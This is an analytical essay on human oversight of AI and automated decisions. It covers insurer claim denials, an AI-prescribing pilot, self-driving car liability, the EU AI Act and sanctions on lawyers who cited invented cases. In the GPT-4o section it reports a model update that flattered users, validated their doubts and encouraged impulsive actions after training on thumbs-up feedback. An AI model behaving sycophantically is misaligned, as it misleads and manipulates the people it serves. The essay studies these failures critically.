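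This argument has some merit. If an insurer covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor can quickly see that the code on a claim isn't one of them. But a doctor who spends a second or so on the claim can't notice that the code is a typing error, or that the patient's file contains a good reason for an exception. Axios reported that Cigna reversed around 80% of the denials that customers appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among all denials was presumably lower, but a careful first reading might have caught some of those errors.

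In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Cigna had pointed out that, even on the plaintiffs' account, doctors used PxDx to deny claims. Drozd found that Cigna's reading of the plan would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that it conflicted with the plan's plain language. California law also requires a licensed professional to make such denials, and Drozd added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly couldn't even provide oversight.

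Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also dismissed the remaining claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after Cigna submitted evidence that their requests had never gone through PxDx. Three other plaintiffs could continue to claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plan properly, and two of them could also continue under California's unfair competition law.

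No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were questioning its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed giving the two remaining named plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask for permission to represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The defendants are Cigna companies, so the case will not settle what the individual doctors should answer for.

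A company that wanted to keep its promise could limit how many denials a doctor signs in an hour, or prevent the doctor from signing a denial before opening the file. Either measure would reduce the savings that made the process attractive, which may be why companies prefer written rules.

### The GPT-4o update

Reviewers who have enough time and notice a problem can still be overruled. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how this happened.

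OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the company said the changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before launch, the update went through automated evaluations, safety evaluations, a trial with a small number of users, and hands-on testing by experts, which staff called "vibe checks". The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model.

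Some expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers didn't explicitly report it as a problem with this update. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

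The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users was a poor test for flattery because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. The thumbs-up signal in training had the same weakness, so the company was relying on the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the fault when it approved the model. The testers' impressions were valuable because they were a separate source of evidence.

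A veto for the testers might not have solved the problem. They had a vague sense that something was off, and a company that cancelled every update on that basis would cancel many good ones. It seems more practical to let uneasy testers delay a launch for a few days, until somebody finds out what is bothering them. With a specific suspicion, OpenAI could have written a sycophancy test before the launch instead of after it.

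OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Adding tests is easier than keeping the first promise, which matters only when an update pleases users but worries experts. Outsiders would rarely hear about an update that OpenAI held back for that reason.

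The company is fairly candid about what went wrong, but it uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who made the decision or mention any consequence for them. By Bovens's definition, this is closer to supplying information than to being accountable.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead eight people in British Columbia, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then killed herself, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). She had been using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had not told the police about her account. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised to the community for that failure.

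The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes allegations by survivors and victims' families who are suing the company. They say that OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting, and that an internal safety team reviewed it and recommended referring the conversations to the police. They also say that the company's leaders vetoed the recommendation in June 2025 and deactivated the account, and that Van Rootselaar was able to register a new one. A complaint described in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* refers to two rejected recommendations.

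The plaintiffs also allege that the decision lay with the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, and that the company put its reputation ahead of people's safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to him. According to EconoTimes, the company says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police. Both sides accept that people at OpenAI reviewed the account and that the company decided against a referral, but they disagree about what the reviewers concluded, who made the decision and why.

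The threshold deserves as much attention as the alleged veto. An attack that is eight months away is hardly imminent, so a reviewer could have applied the rule correctly and still not reported a real danger. But a looser threshold could expose many harmless users to the police, since many people write violent fiction or say terrible things when they are angry. A company could add a middle step, such as reviewing the case again after a month or watching for new accounts by the same person.

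OpenAI said in a court filing in its defence that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). If so, the model's training worked in those exchanges. But a refusal controls only one answer, and it doesn't alert anybody unless the company has a rule that sends repeated refusals to a reviewer.

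The lawsuits are unresolved. British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September 2026, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In November, McIntyre reported, OpenAI asked the court to throw out the lawsuits, arguing that conversations with AI should have the same free-speech protection as books and video games. In December, it argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police and that its position differed from that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. By then, a judge had refused to keep the conversations sealed, apart from narrow redactions. Their release should make it easier to judge whether the reviewers had reason to be alarmed, but it won't show who overruled whom.

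### Named safety officers and board review

Some developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out in advance how to test for the most severe dangers and who decides what to do about them. In the October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and a named Responsible Scaling Officer jointly make the final decision on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. A committee of the board can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision.

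Company rules on approval and escalation make it easier to find out who made a decision, but there is little evidence that they change decisions. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late under the previous version of its policy. This suggests that someone was checking the company's conduct against its rules, but the breach was minor and the company was reporting on itself.

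People can also bypass a review board that is supposed to restrain them. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before public release, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's prior review. The New York Times reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after initially denying it. Employees were supposed to get the board's approval, but evidently the software could be released without it.

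Frameworks also apply only to the dangers they list. OpenAI published its April 2025 framework nine days before it began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The framework's main categories were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves, so it gave the board no particular reason to step in over the update, or over a decision about whether to report one user to the police.

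### Protection for staff who object

An employee who loses an argument with a supervisor may want to take it to someone else. Until 2024, this could be a financial risk for people leaving OpenAI. Vox reported in May that year that, under the company's exit agreements, they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI then said it would drop the terms. Under Anthropic's 2024 framework, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

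California turned some of this into law with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

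The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most contract raters. A catastrophic danger is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. This would give little help to a tester who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, and probably little to an investigator worried about one violent user. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of other illegal conduct, but launching a flattering chatbot isn't obviously illegal.

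Research on corporate fraud gives some reason to think that insiders are worth protecting. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees had exposed about 17% of the frauds it studied at large American companies, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission had. Most of the employees whose names became public said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. But fraud is better suited to whistleblowing than most AI faults are, because it is clearly wrong once someone has the documents. The staff in the GPT-4o case had already told the right people, as had staff in the Tumbler Ridge case if the allegations are correct. They needed someone with the power to stop the decision, and a protected channel helps only if it reaches such a person.

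### Loosening review in stages

In Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, Nolla Health's system doesn't have permission to issue a prescription for the first 100 patients until a physician approves it. After that, physicians see prescriptions only once the system has issued them. Acne is a sensible condition for this pilot because a patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it when a physician calls the next day.

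If physicians found no faults in the first stage's 100 prescriptions, that would be only moderate evidence that the system is safe. The true fault rate could still be around 3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing 100 prescriptions without a fault (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). If a dangerous fault affects one patient in 1,000, the chance that it appears among the first 100 is under 10%. These figures assume that the physicians would recognise every fault they saw.

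The other Utah pilot, Doctronic's, offers a little evidence that physicians are really checking the system's decisions. They disagreed with 9% of its renewals (72% of cases) and 31% of its refusals (28% of cases), or about 15% of decisions overall (0.72 × 0.09 + 0.28 × 0.31 ≈ 0.15). That is five times the rejection rate for commands in Claude Code, and it suggests the physicians weren't simply approving everything. But they mostly corrected the system for being too cautious, so the figure is weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous renewal.

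Before it loosens oversight at each stage, Utah could check whether the physicians catch faulty prescriptions. Nolla could add a few deliberately faulty ones to their queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and make sure that the system never sends them to a pharmacy. A clean record would be good evidence about the AI if the physicians caught nearly all of them, but if they caught only one in seven, the results from the first 100 patients would be very little evidence.

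## When the law holds an individual overseer liable

Courts, licensing boards and prosecutors can punish an overseer even when the employer would prefer not to. In practice they punish doctors, lawyers and people behind the wheel of self-driving cars, but hardly ever the raters who helped train a model. Who gets punished depends mostly on whether anyone can trace a particular failure to one person's decision, and little on how much influence that person has over an AI system.

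### Negligence, discipline, sanctions and criminal charges

People who have suffered harm usually sue for negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Suppose an AI tool marks a chest scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and it later emerges that a tumour was visible. The duty is easy to establish, because radiologists owe one to the patients whose scans they read. Breach depends on whether a competent colleague would have seen the tumour. Causation may be harder to prove. If the cancer was already untreatable, the patient could lose even though the radiologist was careless.

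American courts sometimes judge breach with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the size of the reduction. Say that a second look at a scan costs $10 of the radiologist's time and lowers the chance of missing a tumour by one in 5,000, and that a missed tumour does $500,000 of harm. The second look saves $100 on average, so it is negligent to skip it.

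Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula doesn't work for some AI systems. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, the burden of verifying its output is practically infinite. It seems simpler to say that the doctor's check has no expected benefit, however terrible the loss, because it doesn't reduce the risk. The doctor therefore isn't negligent for skipping it. On either account, negligence law gives reviewers no reason to check for faults they couldn't spot.

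In practice, Htin points out, when nobody can reconstruct why a model failed, a court may reason backwards from the accident and conclude that someone must have been careless. Htin proposes putting more of the duty on companies. A business would be negligent if it gave someone the job of overseeing an AI system without designing that job around human abilities, and courts would presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it had followed a recognised safety standard. Most negligence cases, however, still depend on what a reasonable person would have done.

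A licensing body can discipline a doctor or lawyer whose work falls below the profession's standards, even if no one was harmed. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the resulting care.

Judges can also sanction the people who appear before them. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Criminal liability is much harder to establish, because the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and ordinary carelessness is usually not enough.

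| Route | Who starts it | Does it require actual harm? | Typical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person | Yes | Damages, mostly from an employer or insurer |
| Professional discipline | The licensing body | No | Reprimand, costs, suspension or loss of licence |
| Court sanction | The judge, often at an opponent's request | No | Fine, the opponent's legal fees, referral to the licensing body |
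| Criminal charge | The prosecutor | Depends on the offence | Fine, probation or prison |

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. The employee is often liable too, but most claimants pursue the employer, which has more money. The threat of damages therefore puts less pressure on an employed reviewer than the size of the awards suggests. A licensing body's sanctions are harder to pass on to an employer, because a suspension bars the doctor personally from practising.

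### Why raters are almost never exposed

A rater might carelessly mark a dangerous medical answer as the better of two. If a chatbot gives similar advice a year later, and a stranger follows it and falls ill, the stranger would have trouble showing that the rater owed them any duty. The two had no relationship, and the rater may not have known that the model was for medical use.

Causation would be even harder to prove. The rater's choice was one of thousands used to train the reward model, and the developer tested the finished chatbot before deciding to release it. The stranger would have to prove that the chatbot would have answered differently if this rater had chosen the other answer. Even the developer probably couldn't work that out without retraining the model.

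Other forms of legal liability mostly don't apply to raters either. Most raters have no professional licence at stake in the work and file nothing in court, and a prosecutor would need evidence of something much worse than haste. A typical rater also couldn't pay a large award out of her wages. Her main risk is that the vendor will stop giving her work.

A doctor who approves an AI-written prescription makes a decision about one patient, under her own name, in a record that a court can obtain. A lawyer signs the filing. A safety driver, who supervises a self-driving car during tests, needs no professional qualification beyond a driving licence, but sits at the controls on a public road, where traffic law already places duties on whoever is driving.

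Personal liability tends to fall on people whose decisions affect one case at a time. A supervisor who cuts the time for each review from ten minutes to one may affect thousands of patients, but each patient would find it easier to identify the doctor who signed off on their case.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act specifies what human oversight should involve more fully than most laws do. The high-risk systems it covers include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

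Article 14 concerns the system's design, which is mainly the responsibility of the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest aim because people can know about a bias and still have it. For certain biometric systems, two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

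Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think using it as instructed could create certain serious risks.

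Htin complains that laws like this one require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can do the job. This is a little unfair, since Article 26 requires competence and authority. But neither article limits how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, and the loan-servicing company whose reviewer handled three hundred proposals a day would be a good first case.

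These duties fall on companies and public bodies, which must train and equip the reviewer. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", which include providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller firms. An employee who approves a bad decision isn't an operator, but a self-employed professional could be, because the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page includes individuals who use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes.

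The Act could still affect an employed reviewer indirectly. If her employer has certificates showing that it trained her and gave her the power to stop the system, it can more easily argue that a failure was her fault.

None of these oversight duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation's preamble gives delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

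Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a recruitment system on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending regulation also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

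### European rules on compensation

The AI Act doesn't itself give an injured person a claim for damages. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. Under the proposal, courts would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

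The proposal would have done little to expose reviewers to liability in any case. Its preamble excluded harm that followed from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that a claimant could trace such harm to a person in the ordinary way. A patient suing a radiologist who had relied on an AI reading would therefore have had to prove the whole case under national law.

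The EU did pass a new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026 and which covers products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

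Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defective diagnostic tool misses a tumour and a careless radiologist misses it too, the patient can recover the full amount from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then seek a contribution from the radiologist or hospital if national law permits it. This gives developers a reason to build systems that are safe even when the reviewer isn't paying attention.

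### The Uber test driver

The best-known prosecution of an AI overseer followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber hadn't designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact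 but took no action for another second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking at false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had made other decisions that left Vasquez as almost the only safeguard. It had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage, so they were unlikely to notice a driver who had stopped watching the road.

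Vasquez could brake, steer and watch the road. According to the NTSB, she spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the crash. Investigators found a television programme was streaming on her personal phone and concluded that the phone had distracted her. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

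The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The driver faced criminal charges, but no one at Uber was charged over the braking delay or the decision to put one person in the car. In March 2019, the prosecutor who had reviewed the evidence wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a confidential settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. It also expressed regret and changed its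 testing programme.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits much of this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a blamed operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. Its examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to make sense of a sudden failure after automation had left them with little to do. Htin applies the similar phrase "liability sponge" to Vasquez.

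Vasquez had more control than the term implies, though, because she could have put her phones away and braked. It seems fair to hold her partly responsible. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and Uber had arranged the job so that one lapse could kill someone.

Prosecuting Vasquez also did little to make Uber's cars safer. Before Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had put a second employee back in each car and arranged for the Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. Vasquez was indicted more than a year and a half later. Uber had stronger reasons to make these changes, since Arizona's governor had suspended its testing there and federal investigators were examining its software.

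### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

Vasquez never faced a trial jury, but experiments suggest that people readily blame a human who works with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human Teams* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants, who read about mistakes at a lender, such as rejecting an applicant for discriminatory reasons. Participants judged the human decision-maker more responsible when the other team member was an AI than when it was another person, by an average of about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the decision-maker. They seemed to think that the AI was carrying out instructions and that the human had the real choices.

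Part of this is unsurprising, because a human colleague is someone else to blame. The participants also gave their opinions on short fictional scenarios, without lawyers, witnesses or instructions from a judge. Still, jurors have to decide what was reasonable, and they will bring similar intuitions.

Studies of mock jurors come closer to a legal decision. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked people to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist hadn't used AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. In the cancer case, the figures were 65%, 64% and 79%. Participants sided with the patient more often when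 the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI, but sharing the AI's mistake gave the radiologist little or no clear protection. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

These results give radiologists a reason to follow an AI's alarms whether or not they believe them. Suppose nine out of ten alarms are false. A radiologist who acts on every alarm will never be sued for ignoring one, but will send nine healthy patients for more tests for every sick one. A radiologist who correctly overrules the AI gets no credit in court, because healthy patients don't sue. If the radiologist is there to give an opinion independent of the AI's, liability could undermine that purpose.

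An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), found a related pattern. Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care as more reasonable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. Doctors may therefore be fairly safe from liability when they follow an AI's advice to give standard care.

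Real jurors sometimes hold the company partly liable. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver, George McGee, and 33% to Tesla. McGee had been using Tesla's Autopilot and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. He had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's third of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal. Having to pay an award of that size would give a company a strong reason to change its software, which a driver has little ability to do.

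### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers provide the largest real-world test of personal sanctions for people who are supposed to check an AI's work. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers who don't check can cite them. The conditions for accountability are unusually good here because an invented case is a clear error, a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, and the opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes.

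The first prominent American example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in 2023. Two lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, then stood by them when challenged. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

The number of decisions has grown quickly since then. Charlotin's database held an estimated 712 at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It held 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

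Penalties rose over the same period. A New York judge wrote in April 2025 that they tended to be between $1,500 and $5,000. By December, Bloomberg Government had reported a $15,500 fine in Oregon and an order that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners pay their opponents' lawyers $59,500. Another court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called a Canadian record.

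These are the cases that make the news. When Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026, only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, or 20%, recorded a professional sanction. A sum of money was recorded in 158 entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Some of these sums were the other side's legal fees, and some entries recorded only a warning. In one Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, Law360 reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

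Courts also punish lawyers for how they behave after someone notices the mistake. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, and said it would probably have imposed a smaller penalty if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended and had to serve 90 days of the suspension. Rewarding honesty is sensible because courts need lawyers to admit errors, but it also means that a lawyer who plans to apologise promptly can expect a smaller penalty for not checking.

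The Fifth Circuit said that the problem "shows no sign of abating", despite news stories, training and judges' warnings. It is tempting to conclude that sanctions don't work. The number of recorded decisions, however, depends on four things:

decisions = filings that use AI × share with invented material × share the lawyer fails to catch × share a court notices and writes about

Suppose lawyers use AI in three times as many filings, courts become twice as likely to notice an invented case, and sanctions halve the share of inventions that lawyers fail to catch. The number of decisions would still triple (3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3). Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities, so the total could be rising whether sanctions work fairly well or hardly at all.

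Many of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves, about 59% of the American total. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a separate collection of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents. People representing themselves account for 64% of its entries and lawyers for 18%. Matthew Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes.

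People who represent themselves in court could be a useful comparison group for lawyers. They can use the same AI models, and judges can penalise them, but they have no licence to lose. If professional sanctions make lawyers more careful, the error rate should fall faster among lawyers who use AI than among self-represented people who use it. To test this, a researcher would need to check the citations in a sample of filings, including filings that no judge complained about.

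The number of recorded cases has recently begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Some of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. Subtracting the 1,390 cases in 2026 from the total leaves 944 for earlier years, but the database had only about 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older decisions since then, and will probably find more from this autumn.

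Robert reports that Charlotin credits the decline in the share of filings with invented material, to the extent that it is real, mainly to better AI models and tools. If that is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before. Even specialised legal tools need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which tools that search a legal database before answering hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

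The database does show that the threat of personal sanctions doesn't make every lawyer perform an easy check. Vaquill counted 361 American entries involving lawyers in 2026 by mid-October, compared with 207 in all of 2025, and by then few lawyers could plausibly claim not to know that AI could invent cases. Reviewers of medical or financial decisions have a harder job because they have no equivalent of looking up a citation.

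### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car, called the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, even if it runs a red light or hits a cyclist. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator, which can fine it, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the car's authorisation. The company also commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives it false information, and in some circumstances its managers do too.

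The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, and if the car asks them to take over, their immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. In 2025, the government said it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

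The Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because Uber's test car depended on someone monitoring it so they could intervene at once. A car can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without such monitoring. Parliament has protected people from blame by removing their duty to oversee the car, but a safety driver on a British trial still has that duty.

This arrangement puts the legal pressure on the company that can change the software. It also requires a regulator to decide whether the car is safe enough without a human watching, which is much harder than deciding who to blame after a crash. The Act requires the car to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Few other AI systems have a comparable test. If a regulator has approved a diagnostic tool only as an aid to a doctor, it can't simply excuse the doctor from checking, because it approved the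 tool on the assumption that she would check.

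## How large a penalty would have to be to keep an overseer checking

A doctor who checks an AI tool's output spends time on every case, but she risks a penalty only if she misses a fault and somebody finds out. A simple model of this trade-off shows how large the penalty must be to keep her checking, and why it must grow as the AI improves. The model assumes that she cares only about her own time and the penalty. This is unfair to most doctors, but it shows what the penalty would have to achieve without the help of conscience or habit.

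### The checking inequality

Suppose a reviewer can approve an AI's output unread or check it first. Five quantities matter:

- *c* is the cost to her of a careful check, in time and effort.
- *p* is the probability that the output is seriously wrong.
- *d* is the probability that a check catches the fault, if there is one.
- *t* is the probability that someone traces a missed fault to her.
- *F* is the penalty she then pays.

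If she approves the output unread, her expected penalty is p × t × F. If she checks, she pays *c* and still misses some faults, so her expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × t × F. Checking is the cheaper choice when

p × d × t × F > c

If a check takes $5 of the overseer's time and *d* and *t* are both 0.5, the penalty must exceed $20 divided by *p*.

| Outputs that are seriously wrong | Penalty needed | Average number of unread approvals before someone traces an avoidable miss to her |
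|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | 400,000 |

The last column explains the other two. With one bad output in 1,000, a reviewer who never checks gets through 4,000 cases on average before she is held accountable for an avoidable miss. By then she has saved $20,000 of effort, so a smaller penalty would still leave her better off than if she had checked. At 300 cases a day, 4,000 cases take about 13 working days. With one bad output in 100,000, she could go on for more than five years, and many careless reviewers would have changed jobs by then.

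Improving the AI can let more bad outputs through. If the penalty is $20,000, the reviewer checks only if more than 10 outputs in 10,000 are bad. When 12 are bad, she checks and catches half, so six get through. If the developer reduces the number to nine, she stops checking and all nine get through.

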